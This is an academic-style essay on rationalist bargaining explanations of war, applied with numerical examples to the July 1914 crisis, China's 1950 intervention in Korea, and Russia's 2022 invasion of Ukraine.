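In equilibrium, Alice and Bob never play, however good their rolls. Suppose Bob plays only with a 4 or more, which looks good enough on its own. Alice then can't win with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can reason the same way, so a 5 can't win either. That leaves only 6s, which tie, so both players would pay the fee for nothing.

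Fey and Ramsay prove the same result for a wide class of crises in which either side can choose a settlement, and war happens only if both stand firm. They show that the result also holds under some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as taking information at face value.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's result has nothing to do with optimism, and follows from letting one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. To illustrate this, Slantchev and Tarar modify an ordinary bargaining game so that the side satisfied with the status quo can always reopen talks, and the dissatisfied side cannot attack in the meantime. The satisfied side never concedes anything because it doesn't have to, and war never occurs, whatever either side believes, even if the dissatisfied side would do much better by fighting.

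A warning can make a state less confident of winning without persuading it to offer enough to guarantee peace. Suppose an opponent's chance of winning a war is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on whether it is weak, moderate or strong, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. The state making the offers thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent is strong and a one in three chance that it is moderate. Its best first offer is 0.15 of the prize, which only a weak opponent would accept. If the opponent refuses, the state should raise its estimate of the chance that the opponent is strong to 47 per cent. If it could then make one more offer, it would still do better to offer 0.4 and risk war with a strong opponent than to offer the 0.65 that would guarantee peace.

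On war between states, Slantchev and Tarar have the better argument, because a government can usually attack without its enemy's consent. Serbia could not make Austria keep negotiating in July 1914. The two pairs of scholars also define optimism differently. For Fey and Ramsay, both sides must expect to do better by fighting than by settling. In Slantchev and Tarar's main model, the state that makes the offer always prefers a deal, and it is optimistic only in believing that its opponent is weak enough to accept poor terms. This kind of optimism describes German hopes in early July quite well, but it doesn't explain why governments on both sides would welcome war when it came.

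*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, by Alexandre Debs, starts from the fact that Russia's general mobilization delighted both its French allies and its German enemies. Debs argues that a state may attack because it has good information about the military balance, or because it is so resolved that it will fight even if it expects to lose. The enemy can't tell which, so it learns less from the decision to attack.

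Suppose Germany thinks there is an even chance that Russia has secret reasons to expect victory. If Russia would attack only for those reasons, an attack would prove that it had them. If there is also an even chance that Russia is resolved enough to attack regardless, an attack raises the probability that it has secret reasons only from a half to two thirds. Germany couldn't learn much from confident Russian statements either, because predicting victory protects leaders' honour and motivates their troops, whatever the leaders believe.

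Hidden resolve alone is probably not enough to avoid Fey and Ramsay's result, which already allows for private information about the costs of war. It presumably also matters that in Debs's account one state can decide on its own to attack.

Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because their resolve was high, while the French and Germans welcomed a justification for their own offensive plans. The Russian case supports his mechanism but is a poor example of optimism. The French and German reaction is ambiguous, because Bethmann had good political reasons to welcome a Russian mobilization whatever he thought of Germany's chances. The mobilization let him present the war to the Social Democrats as defensive.

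### Germany's promise to Austria

None of this explains why Germany gave a weaker ally so much control over its policy. A separate article, *After Sarajevo* (Zagare 2009), models that decision as a game between the two allies. Austria decides whether to confront Serbia, and Germany then decides whether to support it. If Germany refuses, Austria has to back down and may then look for another ally. Germany doesn't know whether Austria would desert it, and Austria doesn't know whether Germany would fight to keep the alliance.

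Suppose Germany would lose 2 if Austria backed down but stayed loyal, 5 in a war, and 10 if Austria deserted. Refusing support is worse than war if the chance of desertion is above three in eight. Germany gains nothing by offering half its support, so it should either back Austria fully or not at all. Zagare's full game has an equilibrium with uncertain support, but only if Germany thinks Austria is probably loyal, and he rules it out based on the evidence.

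The Kaiser had failed to stand by Austria in 1912 and 1913, so Austria had reason to doubt Germany. It sent Count Hoyos to Berlin with a letter from its emperor asking what Germany would do. Bethmann feared that if Germany refused support, Austria would either defect or collapse as a great power, both of which Zagare counts as forms of disloyalty.

The weak point of this game is that German support leads straight to conflict, whereas the Kaiser and Bethmann expected Russia to stay out. If they thought backing Austria would probably do Germany very little harm, they had reason to do it regardless of how loyal Austria was. Their expectation supports Zagare's explanation of the wider war, but it also makes his explanation of the blank check less necessary.

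### Why 1914 and not 1913?

Jack Levy and William Mulligan's *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021) compares the July crisis with the Balkan crises of 1912–13, which did not lead to a general war. Europe had much the same alliances and weapons during the earlier crises, so these can't fully explain why war broke out in 1914, and the comparison can help identify what had changed.

Germany's policy was one difference. Germany declined an Austrian request for military support during the First Balkan War, and Zagare notes that when Germany objected to earlier Austrian plans to push Serbia hard, Austria dropped them. Serbia had also emerged from the Balkan Wars larger and stronger, which made Austria more afraid of waiting.

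The other difference was the assassination. It gave the Austrian war party a cause and removed one of its most powerful opponents, since Franz Ferdinand had opposed war with Serbia in 1913. Austria's foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, had not been among the hardliners, but after the murder he wanted a final reckoning with Serbia. Only the Hungarian premier, István Tisza, still opposed war.

Scholars disagree about how much the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mattered. Zagare cites Richard Ned Lebow, who argues that there would have been no war that summer without it, and others who think another event would soon have set off the same war. The assassination changed neither the military balance nor the cost of fighting, so the bargaining model has to treat it as a sudden rise in Austria's resolve. The model can then trace what followed, but it can't explain why the assassination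 raised Austria's resolve.

### One momentous mistake

Myerson is willing to drop the assumption of rationality for one decision, the German invasion of Belgium. Under the Schlieffen Plan, Germany would respond to a threat from Russia by attacking France through Belgium, which was likely to bring Britain into the war. Supporters of the plan thought Germany could not defeat Russia while holding off France, but Germany did so later in the war. Myerson thinks it would have been easier in 1914, when a neutral Belgium would have shortened the front.

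On 1 August the Kaiser suggested sending most of the army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him this was impossible because the army had no plan for it. A small group had prepared the only plan in secret, so Germany's political leaders could not question it until it was too late. Moltke may have had personal motives too, since his uncle had won fame by defeating France in 1870.

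The British reasoned that a government willing to launch such an invasion must be aiming to dominate the continent, and that this was a reason to fight it. Neither they nor the rest of Europe saw the invasion as a planning error. Rational observers can draw a badly wrong conclusion if they assume that a surprising action was a rational choice.

Myerson's argument helps explain why the war became so large. It can't explain the Austrian attack on Serbia, which came first, and Germany and Russia might have fought under any German plan. The mistake also didn't require anyone to reason badly in August. An organization that had prepared only one option left its leaders with a terrible choice, and a model that treats Germany as a unitary actor would leave this out.

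### Several mechanisms in one crisis

To some extent, the explanations apply to different decisions. Germany's belief that Russia was bluffing helps to explain the blank check, while fear of Russia's growth explains why German leaders were willing to take the risk. The mechanisms can also make each other worse. A crisis that involves several of them together therefore does not count against the theory.

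The July 1914 crisis is not very strong evidence for the bargaining model, because a crisis with five great powers and thousands of surviving documents will contain some sign of every obstacle to a settlement that the model allows for. Finding signs of an obstacle does not show that Europe would have stayed at peace without it.

The difference matters most for prevention. If Germany mainly misjudged Russian and British resolve, an earlier and firmer warning might have stopped it from encouraging Austria. Berlin's change of course on 29 July is some evidence for this. If German leaders mainly feared what Russia could demand in 1917, the same warning would have done little to reassure them, and proof that Russia was determined to fight might even have strengthened the case for acting early.

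## Case study: China's intervention in Korea in 1950

In October 1950, China warned the United States that it would act if American troops entered North Korea. They entered anyway, and within weeks the two countries were at war. Because China gave this warning, the case is a good test of the idea that states can avoid war by revealing their resolve. In contrast, nobody can know whether an earlier and firmer British warning would have restrained Germany in July 1914. The Korean case is also puzzling, because China had ways to make its warning more convincing but hid the army that would have proved it was serious.

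### From Inchon to the November offensive

Communist North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and American troops under United Nations command came to the South's defence. By early August, China had more than 250,000 soldiers on its border with Korea, according to Chen Jian's *The Sino-Soviet Alliance and China's Entry into the Korean War* (1992). On 15 September the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, landed a force at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, and the North Korean army soon collapsed. The American government then had to choose whether to stop at the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, or to unify Korea by force.

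South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel first, around 1 October 1950. The China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950), published in Hong Kong on 2 October, reported a speech in which Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, said that China would not "stand idle" if imperialists invaded its neighbour. On 3 October Zhou gave a more specific warning to the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, and India passed it on. American troops crossed the parallel on 7 October.

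The next day Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, ordered his army into Korea. He halted it on 12 October, after the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin went back on a promise of air cover, but decided on 13 October to go ahead without Soviet air cover. Chen dates the main crossing of the Yalu, the river between China and Korea, to 19 October. A chapter of the US Army's official history, available on Korean War Online as *The Chinese Take a Hand*, puts the first crossings as early as 14 October, but Mao's orders make that unlikely.

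On 25 October Chinese troops attacked the UN forces advancing towards the Yalu. They defeated several South Korean units and an American regiment, then broke off the fighting in the first week of November and withdrew into the mountains. MacArthur resumed his advance on 24 November. The Chinese attacked again the next day and drove the UN army out of the North. The war went on until 1953.

### A warning that cost nothing

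The version of Zhou's message that reached Washington was more definite than the Chinese record of it. In a circular telegram of 5 October, James Webb (1950), the acting secretary of state, told American diplomats that China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. In the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that if the Americans crossed, China would *guan*, a verb that can mean anything from taking an interest to taking charge. He did not explicitly exempt South Koreans.

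Zhou also seems not to have expected the warning to stop the Americans. When Panikkar pointed out that they might cross the 38th parallel within twelve hours, while the Indian government would need eighteen to act effectively on his report, Zhou answered that this was the Americans' affair.

China could have told Panikkar the same thing if it had been bluffing, as Secretary of State Dean Acheson pointed out to the British on 4 October. He said that the Chinese could disavow a private conversation, and that if they wanted to join the poker game they would have to put more on the table.

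Panikkar's record as a messenger also made China's warning harder to believe. In September he had reported that China would stay out of Korea unless a world war began, and about a week later he reported the opposite. Alan Kirk (1950), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed the new report in a telegram to Acheson on 29 September and dismissed it as part of a Chinese bluff. Panikkar's deputy later recalled, according to Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal*, that Panikkar liked to describe how he had hoodwinked Western diplomats.

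So far the case fits Fearon's argument about words that cost nothing, since Zhou's did not change American policy.

### American misjudgement

Most American officials doubted that China would intervene in Korea on a large scale, but Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, finds that even the doubters grew more worried as threats and intelligence reports came in. Their views moved in the right direction, as they would if officials were weighing the evidence, but may not have moved far enough. Many accounts blame American leaders for ignoring a clear threat, whether through wishful thinking or because MacArthur's intelligence was poor, which Ovodenko finds too simple. British, Belgian and Swiss diplomats also thought the Chinese were probably bluffing, so a bias peculiar to MacArthur or Washington can't fully explain the Americans' doubts.

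MacArthur's headquarters is easier to fault for its misjudgment in November. By then Chinese soldiers had already fought his troops, and fighting is about as strong a signal as a state can send. Yet his staff still thought that he had 440,000 men facing at most 70,000 Chinese, an advantage of more than six to one. There were actually over 300,000 Chinese, which made the advantage less than three to two. China had shown that it was willing to fight, but not how strong it was, and the pause after the first clashes made a small intervention seem more plausible.

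### When a strong side gains by looking weak

The economist Thomas Schelling wondered in the 1960s why China had entered Korea so secretly, since a large and conspicuous force might have persuaded the UN command to stop halfway up the peninsula. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, answers with a model in which a state's chance of winning depends partly on what its enemy believes. An enemy that expects a hard fight will prepare for one, so a strong state wants to look strong while bargaining but weak if war breaks out.

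Suppose China demands a share of a prize worth 1, and the United States can accept or fight. If it fights, it can first make extra preparations, which reduce its payoff by 0.15. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. A strong China would have a 0.8 chance of beating an unprepared United States but only a 0.5 chance of beating a prepared one. For a weak China, those chances would be 0.2 and 0.1.

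Preparing raises the American chance of winning by 0.3 if China is strong but by only 0.1 if China is weak, so it is worthwhile only against a strong China. The United States should therefore prepare only if it puts the chance that China is strong above one in four. It would concede up to 0.7 if it knew China was strong, but at most 0.25 if it knew China was weak.

A strong China can either demand 0.7 or copy the more modest demand that a weak China makes, which is 0.4 in this example. No weak China would demand 0.7, because the United States would probably refuse and then fight fully prepared. In one equilibrium, the United States rejects the large demand 92 per cent of the time and, without preparing, rejects the modest one 20 per cent of the time. Both options are then worth 0.47 to a strong China, so it is willing to choose either.

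If China is initially equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong China makes the modest demand a third of the time. After hearing that demand, the United States puts the chance that China is strong at one in four, which is just too low to make preparing worthwhile. The United States is usually right to think that China is weak, but occasionally it is wrong and the result is a disaster. A rational American government could therefore have misjudged China this badly.

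With these numbers, a strong China that makes the modest demand hopes for a refusal, because peace would give it 0.4 and war with an unprepared enemy would give it 0.75. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war. When surprise is worth less relative to the modest demand, a strong state can pretend to be weak without risking war, and it settles for poorer terms.

The example still has a bargaining range, because both sides would be better off than in the surprise war if China got between 0.75 and 0.85. But the United States would offer that much only if it knew how strong China was, and if it knew, it could prepare and would then offer no more than 0.7. If it could promise not to use what it learned, China would have less reason to hide its strength. A commitment problem is therefore part of the reason China's strength is hard to reveal. Fearon had noticed that Japan faced the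 same difficulty in 1904.

In Slantchev's model, strong states pretend to be weak less often when surprise becomes more valuable, because their opponents take precautions on weaker suspicions. If a strong China's chance of beating an unprepared enemy rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the United States would prepare once it put the chance that China was strong above one in six. A strong China would then make the modest demand only a fifth of the time.

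The model also suggests a limit to Fey and Ramsay's argument that an enemy's willingness to fight should make a state less confident of winning. A state that has deliberately misled its enemy has less reason to lose confidence, because it knows that its deception contributed to the enemy's willingness to fight. When MacArthur advanced in November, Chinese commanders had no need to suppose that he knew something they didn't.

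### Was China hiding its strength?

The military evidence fits Slantchev's explanation well. The UN forces controlled the air, and MacArthur told President Harry Truman on 15 October that if the Chinese tried to intervene "there would be the greatest slaughter". Chinese troops marched over mountain roads and hid themselves and their equipment during the day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man stood still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't. Peng Dehuai, who commanded these troops, later wrote that he had made them look weak during the November pause to draw the enemy forward.

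The explanation works less well for early October, because China had not yet decided whether to intervene. On 3 October, the day of Zhou's warning, the Soviet ambassador Roshchin (1950) forwarded a message from Mao to Stalin in a ciphered telegram. Mao feared that a few poorly equipped divisions would lose, and that an open war with the United States would ruin his plans for peaceful reconstruction. He thought it better to wait, but added that "a final decision has not been taken on this question".

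Before this telegram was available, Chen concluded that Mao had decided on 2 October to fight. He relied on a different version of Mao's message from the Chinese archives, in which Mao told Stalin that China would send troops, but Mao seems never to have sent that version. It is therefore risky to date a secret decision from one government's papers, especially when officials choose which to release.

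When Zhou spoke to Panikkar, the Chinese leaders were still arguing about what to do, as the British cabinet was in July 1914. Zhou was therefore neither bluffing in the usual sense nor hiding a firm intention to fight. Slantchev's model does not allow for this indecision.

Donggil Kim's *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016) makes the feigned weakness argument harder to apply even to mid-October. Kim argues that Chinese leaders expected the UN advance to stop on a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan once their troops arrived, which would have left them in control of northern Korea without a fight. That plan could work only if the Americans knew the Chinese troops were there. Mao may have wanted to hide his troops while they were moving and exposed to air attack, and reveal them once they had dug in. His instructions of 14 October, which Chen quotes, fit this reading because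 they called for two or three defensive lines and no offensive for six months unless the UN attacked. The UN forces advanced too quickly for the Chinese to build those lines.

### Could any signal have worked?

Mao's willingness to fight the Americans seems to have depended a good deal on the losses and risks he expected. This matters because better signals would have been useless if he was determined to fight whatever the Americans did. Chen does find that Chinese leaders were inclined to enter the war even before Inchon, and thinks Mao saw Korea's fate as bound up with both China's security and the wider communist revolution. Kim also finds that Mao was eager to intervene in July and August. But North Korea was winning then, and Chinese help might have finished the war with few losses. In October, when intervention had become much more dangerous, Mao twice told Stalin that China would stay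 out.

Some of Mao's reasons for fighting amount to a commitment problem. He told his colleagues in August that an American victory in Korea would make the United States a threat to China. In October he worried that an enemy on the Yalu would tie down his northeastern army and control southern Manchuria's electricity supply. American leaders could say that they had no hostile intentions toward China, but they could not bind themselves or their successors. More convincing Chinese threats could have solved this problem only by keeping the Americans away from the border.

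*Reconsidering China's Decision to Enter the Korean War* (2023) argues that Mao's main purpose was to gain Stalin's trust, and with it Soviet protection and aid for his new government. If so, fighting brought China something that the United States could not offer in a settlement, much as Butt thinks that only a war could restore America's reputation in 2003. This would narrow the bargaining range, but Mao's hesitation in October suggests that there was a limit to what he would risk for Stalin's trust.

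The strongest evidence that a signal could have worked comes from American policy before Inchon. On 11 September, Truman approved instructions that MacArthur should not begin ground operations north of the parallel if major Chinese or Soviet forces had entered North Korea or announced that they would. By 9 October, MacArthur's orders were to keep fighting any Chinese troops he met, as long as he had a reasonable chance of success. Slantchev's *Military Threats* (2011) concludes that China could have deterred the Americans by entering openly in the second half of September, but that by early October it was too late without open Soviet support. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, working from Mao's telegrams, likewise saw the decision to cross the parallel as the last chance for peace. He thought Mao would eventually have attacked even if the Americans had stopped short of the Yalu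 after crossing.

In September, however, China had neither decided to fight nor finished preparing its troops. By the time Mao was committed, an open display of force as a costly signal would have been riskier, because it would have exposed his army to American bombers, and much less likely to prevent a war.

China's intervention counts most strongly against the idea that a state which sends no costly signal is probably bluffing. That inference is most reliable when a state can show its strength without losing it, for example by parading an army that the enemy could not easily destroy. When strength depends on surprise, the states with the most hidden strength may have the best reason to conceal it, so the lack of a signal is much weaker evidence of a bluff.

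## Case study: Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Unlike China, which hid its army before attacking in Korea, Russia massed troops around Ukraine in plain view, and American officials publicly described its invasion plan in advance. Russia still invaded on 24 February 2022. If private information caused the war, the information that mattered must have been about something other than the plan.

### From Crimea to Kyiv

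In February 2014, mass protests drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych. Russia then annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 reduced the fighting but did not settle the conflict. *Commitment problems and the failure of the Minsk process* (D'Anieri, 2023) argues that a commitment problem, separate from the dispute over territory, was an obstacle to peace.

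Russia built up its forces near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again that autumn. In December it published draft treaties that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO and pulled NATO's forces back to their 1997 positions, before the alliance expanded eastwards. NATO refused to rule out Ukrainian membership. When Russia invaded, its main attack was towards Kyiv, where it meant to replace President Volodymyr Zelensky's government. The attack failed, and Russian troops had left the area by early April.

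Three of the main bargaining explanations come from a 2024 symposium in the journal *Conflict Management and Peace Science*. In the introduction, Wolford sorts the possible mechanisms into "costly war" and "costly peace". The second kind covers cases where avoiding war is expensive too, as when Eisenhower worried about paying to deter the Soviet Union forever. On either account, the very common explanation that President Vladimir Putin invaded because he wanted Ukraine is incomplete. It explains why there was a dispute, but not why he and Zelensky failed to find a deal that was better for both than years of fighting.

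### What the Kremlin didn't know

Spaniel doubted that imperfect information explained the final move to war in Iraq, but thinks it does explain this invasion. In *Information problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, İdrisoğlu and Spaniel (2024) argue that chronic problems in Russia's civil–military institutions left the army unready for war and the Kremlin unaware of it. Ukraine had reports of these problems and knew its own resolve better than Russia did. The Kremlin therefore demanded more than Ukraine would concede.

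Suppose control over Ukraine is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. Russia puts its chance of winning at 0.9, while Ukraine puts Russia's chance at 0.5. Russia therefore demands at least 0.75, but Ukraine will concede at most 0.65, so there is no deal. If Russia had shared Ukraine's estimate, it would have accepted as little as 0.35.

Ukraine could not easily have corrected the mistake. A Russian leader would have dismissed Ukraine's claims about Russian weakness as bluster, and any details convincing enough to change his mind would have helped him repair his army.

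The failed attack on Kyiv is good evidence that Russia was too optimistic, but weaker evidence that Ukraine had judged the balance correctly. According to Taipei Times (2026), the CIA and Britain's MI6 foresaw the invasion but assumed Russia would win quickly, and Zelensky's government was thoroughly unprepared. Ukrainian leaders rejected Russia's demands while many of them doubted that a full invasion was coming, so their refusal does not show that they expected to survive one.

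The explanation does not require Ukraine to have been confident in its chances, though. A country that cares enough about its independence may fight even when it is likely to lose, and if the Kremlin underestimated how much Ukraine cared, it would still have demanded too much.

### A closing window

*Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Smith 2024) applies the logic of preventive war. If Russia expected Ukraine to grow stronger, Russia had reason to fight while it still held the advantage. Smith finds the same logic relevant to Ukraine's decisions. It could apply, for instance, if promising to stay neutral would have left Ukraine weaker when Russia made its next demand. Finland had a similar fear when Stalin asked for its islands in 1939.

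Smith also argues that, by this logic, the claim that NATO provoked the invasion is flawed, since it usually means that NATO threatened Russia. As Fearon noted, a declining state can start a preventive war without fearing an attack, and a Ukraine able to refuse Russia's demands does not threaten Russia's survival.

*Putin's Preventive War* (2025), by the political scientist Barry Posen, makes the fullest case that Russia did fear for its security. Posen cites years of Russian warnings about NATO, the military problems that NATO forces in Ukraine would have created for Russia, and the steady growth of Western military cooperation with Ukraine after 2014. In his view, this cooperation made it seem that Russia would soon be unable to stop Ukraine from joining NATO. He concedes that his theory can't explain why the war began when it did.

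Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, reply that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO. In 2008 France and Germany blocked an American effort to put it on a formal path to membership, and NATO said that Ukraine would become a member but gave no date. No later American president pushed for membership. Shortly before the invasion, the German chancellor told Putin that Ukraine would not join in the next thirty years. Russia also planned the war on the assumption that NATO would not intervene, which is odd if Russian leaders saw the alliance as a military danger.

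Goldgeier and Taylor think that Putin was losing his ability to control Ukraine, and that he chose war after everything else he had tried had failed. They regard this motive as imperial, and therefore as an alternative to preventive war. In the bargaining model, it can be both. The model requires that Russia value control of Ukraine and expect to have less of it later, whether it wants that control for safety or for glory. Putin's motives matter a great deal for assigning blame and for judging what might have satisfied him, but they don't determine whether there was a commitment problem.

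Putin reportedly rejected peace terms in 2022, and again in 2025, that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO (Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen 2026, *Correspondence*). This counts against NATO membership being his main concern, although he may also have doubted that Ukraine would keep its word. In the same exchange, Posen says the preventive motive was probably one of several.

The commitment explanation also depends partly on the informational one, because Putin's estimate of the costs of war affects how large a shift in power would rule out a deal. Powell's condition requires the growth in Ukraine's fighting power to exceed the bargaining surplus, which in a simple case equals the combined costs of war. A fairly small shift would have been enough if Putin expected those costs to be 0.1 of the stakes, but if he had expected 0.6, Ukraine would have had to be growing stronger extraordinarily fast.

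### Politics at home

De Vogel and Sun (2024), in *Crisis bargaining, domestic politics and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, largely reject the idea that Putin wanted a war for the sake of his own position. Because of the structure of his regime, domestic opposition did little to restrain him. War stood to enrich Putin and certain groups around him, but it was unlikely to shift power at home in his favour. They think the evidence better fits the explanation that he believed Ukraine was bluffing, or hoped that fighting would move Ukrainian politics in a pro-Russian direction.

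If Putin thought Ukraine was bluffing, better information might have kept the peace. But if he wanted a friendly government in Kyiv, Zelensky could hardly have offered him that in a settlement. Such a government would also have kept promises to Russia that Zelensky's successors might have broken, so installing it by force would have avoided the commitment problem.

Later research complicates the account of domestic politics. *The Domestic Political Economy of War* finds that support for Putin rose sharply in provinces with larger ethnic Russian populations after both the annexation of Crimea and the 2022 invasion. War therefore brought him political gains, but that does not show that he went to war to get them. Troitskiy (2026), in *Offsetting Audience Costs*, finds that the Kremlin negotiated with domestic actors on the eve of the invasion to limit defections and to settle who would answer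 for risky decisions. This suggests that domestic constraints mattered to Putin.

### Optimism between unequal states

Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities by one widely used index. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) asks how both sides in such an unequal contest can rationally see a path to victory. In his model, the stronger side makes a harsh demand because it hopes the weaker side will collapse in the first battle, which would remove any need for concessions. The weaker side refuses because it hopes to survive that battle and then outlast an opponent that cares less.

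Suppose control of Ukraine is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If Ukraine collapses quickly, Russia gets both years' value. If Ukraine survives, it keeps this year's value and the two sides divide next year's. Each side loses 0.2 by fighting. Russia estimates the chance of collapse at 0.7 and otherwise expects to get half of next year's value, so it expects 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.35 from war. Ukraine, which knows its own army better, estimates its chance of survival at 0.7 and expects a tired Russia to leave it 0.8 of next year's value, so it expects 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.06. These expectations add up to 2.41, but the total value is only 2, so no deal can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

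Debs also questions the popular idea that weak states fight strong ones because they can't trust a strong state to stop making demands. In his model, a weak state with this worry simply asks for better terms at the start.

Debs's argument fits Russia well. Putin expected Ukraine to collapse, and Debs notes that most Western analysts did too, which makes the expectation harder to dismiss as irrational. The argument fits Ukraine less well because it requires that Ukraine's government foresaw the attack and expected to survive it. Debs uses the war in Ukraine only as an opening example and tests the model on the Pacific War of 1941–45.

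### NATO as a third player

All these models have two sides, but Russia's prospects depended heavily on whether the West would arm Ukraine. *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War* (Rosa and Benati, 2025) treats the United States and NATO as a third player. In its account, the West preferred to stay out in 2014 and Ukraine preferred losing territory to fighting alone, so Russia took Crimea almost without resistance. By 2022, Russia wanted the whole country, Ukraine preferred fighting to conceding, and the West preferred supporting Ukraine to seeing Russia absorb it.

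Once Ukraine is certain to stand firm, the outcome depends on Russia and the West. Rosa and Benati score each side's outcomes by rank, with higher numbers better:

| | West supports Ukraine | West stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia invades | Russia 1, West 2 | Russia 8, West 1 |
| Russia holds back | Russia 2, West 4 | Russia 3, West 6 |

No cell is stable. If the West stays out, Russia invades, but then the West supports Ukraine and Russia would do better to hold back. If Russia holds back, the West sees no need for support. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, with Russia invading two thirds of the time and the West supporting Ukraine five sixths of the time.

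Rosa and Benati warn against taking these odds literally, because ranks don't measure how much worse one outcome is than another. If a war against a Western-backed Ukraine were worth −8 to Russia instead of 1, the ranking would be the same, but the West would support Ukraine only a third of the time. They then add uncertainty about each side's costs and conclude that Russia underestimated the chance of Western intervention.

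Their ranking assumes much of what it should explain. In it, Russia prefers war against an isolated Ukraine even to a Ukrainian surrender, partly because war would teach other former Soviet states a lesson. Given that preference, no deal was possible. They also call the stakes indivisible because Russia wanted all of Ukraine. But Russia had tolerated a divided Ukraine for eight years, and Ukraine's alliances and the powers of its regions can vary by degree.

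In this account, a firm Western promise might deter Russia but also make Ukraine reckless. In *The role of moral hazard in the Ukraine war*, published by the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2026) argues that false American promises increased Ukraine's appetite for risk and helped provoke the war. But Ukraine did not act recklessly in the last months of peace, whatever effect the promises had over two decades.

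### Why the warnings failed

In November 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow and told Nikolai Patrushev, a close adviser to Putin, that the United States knew about the invasion plan and that the West would respond severely. According to Massicot (2023), Patrushev said nothing about the invasion, but Burns took his look to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted.

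Revealing a secret should help prevent a war if the secret is what stops the two sides from reaching a deal. But the Americans revealed Russia's intentions, which Putin already knew. They could not tell him that Ukraine would hold out or that his army would perform badly, because they expected the opposite. In the first example above, publishing the invasion plan would leave both estimates unchanged, Russia's at 0.9 and Ukraine's at 0.5.

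The threat of severe consequences was more relevant, but it was only verbal, and in December President Joe Biden publicly ruled out sending American troops. Disclosure could still make the war more damaging to Russia. Gurantz (2024) argues that openness, together with military restraint and honest diplomacy, can stop an aggressor from shifting the blame. That may have helped unite Western governments after the invasion, but that unity could have deterred Putin only if he had expected it.

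Many European governments did not believe the warnings either. According to the Taipei Times account, they remembered the dubious intelligence used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Ukraine had the most to lose by ignoring the warnings, yet it did not mobilize. It held a small exercise with 8,500 troops in November 2021 and played down the danger in public. About 200 national guardsmen were defending Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, when Russian forces landed there, although the Americans had named the airport as a likely target.

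Part of the reason was disbelief, but Ukrainian leaders were also unsure what kind of attack to expect. They feared a coup, an assassination or a limited offensive in the Donbas. Mobilizing could have frightened investors and voters, creating the instability Russia would need for a coup. Zelensky later said open talk of invasion would have cost the country $7 billion a month. He also didn't know how much the West would help, which made it riskier to give Russia an excuse to attack.

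In the standard model, uncertainty about an opponent's resolve tempts a state to gamble. But uncertainty about the form of an attack, or about whether allies will help, can make a state more cautious. Caution kept Ukraine from mobilizing, which would have been a costly signal of resolve. Without that signal, Putin had one less reason to believe that Ukraine would resist. As in Korea, the lack of a signal was poor evidence of weak resolve, although Ukraine was not trying to lure anyone into war.

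### Ignorance inside an autocracy

Putin has said for years that Ukrainians and Russians are one people. Goldgeier and Taylor consider this belief the most important cause of the war. It raises the value of Ukraine to Putin, which lowers the cost of war relative to the stakes and narrows the bargaining range. It also suggests that Ukrainians will not fight hard against Russia, which makes victory look easy. The bargaining model can account for the higher value because it takes leaders' goals as given. It has more trouble explaining the expectation of an easy victory, because it assumes that rational leaders who see the same facts will reach the same estimate of their chances.

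*The autocrat's intelligence paradox* blames Putin for the intelligence failure behind the invasion because he presided over a system with little capacity for dispassionate assessment. The paper finds this weakness typical of autocracies, including the Soviet Union.

This kind of ignorance probably does not count as private information. Russian officers knew about their army's defects but Putin did not, and some reports of the defects had reached Ukraine. The incentive to misrepresent was inside Russia, where subordinates gained by telling Putin what he wanted to hear. A model that treats Russia as a unitary actor can include the resulting disagreement about who would win, but not what caused it.

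A rational ruler should also allow for flattery. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his army is ready. His commanders always say it is ready when it is, and they say the same 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. A report that the army is ready should then raise his estimate only to about 56 per cent. An autocrat may sensibly choose frightened subordinates to avoid a coup, but he should then recognise that he learns little from their reports.

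Putin had other grounds for confidence, including the easy seizure of Crimea and the opinion of foreign analysts. Ukraine's resolve was also private information in the ordinary sense, so the informational explanation is partly right even on a strict definition. But to the extent that Putin believed his own officials, the explanation must also assume the kind of faulty reasoning that Lake saw on both sides in Iraq, and any signal from Ukraine might have failed to convince him.

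### Why the war has gone on

If the two sides fought because they disagreed about who would win, the fighting should have reduced that disagreement. By April 2022 Putin had seen that Ukraine would resist and that his army was weaker than he had thought. From November 2022 there were few surprising changes in territory. The Belfer Center's *From Stalemate to Settlement* (2024) notes that the front line moved fewer than 20 miles in over a year.

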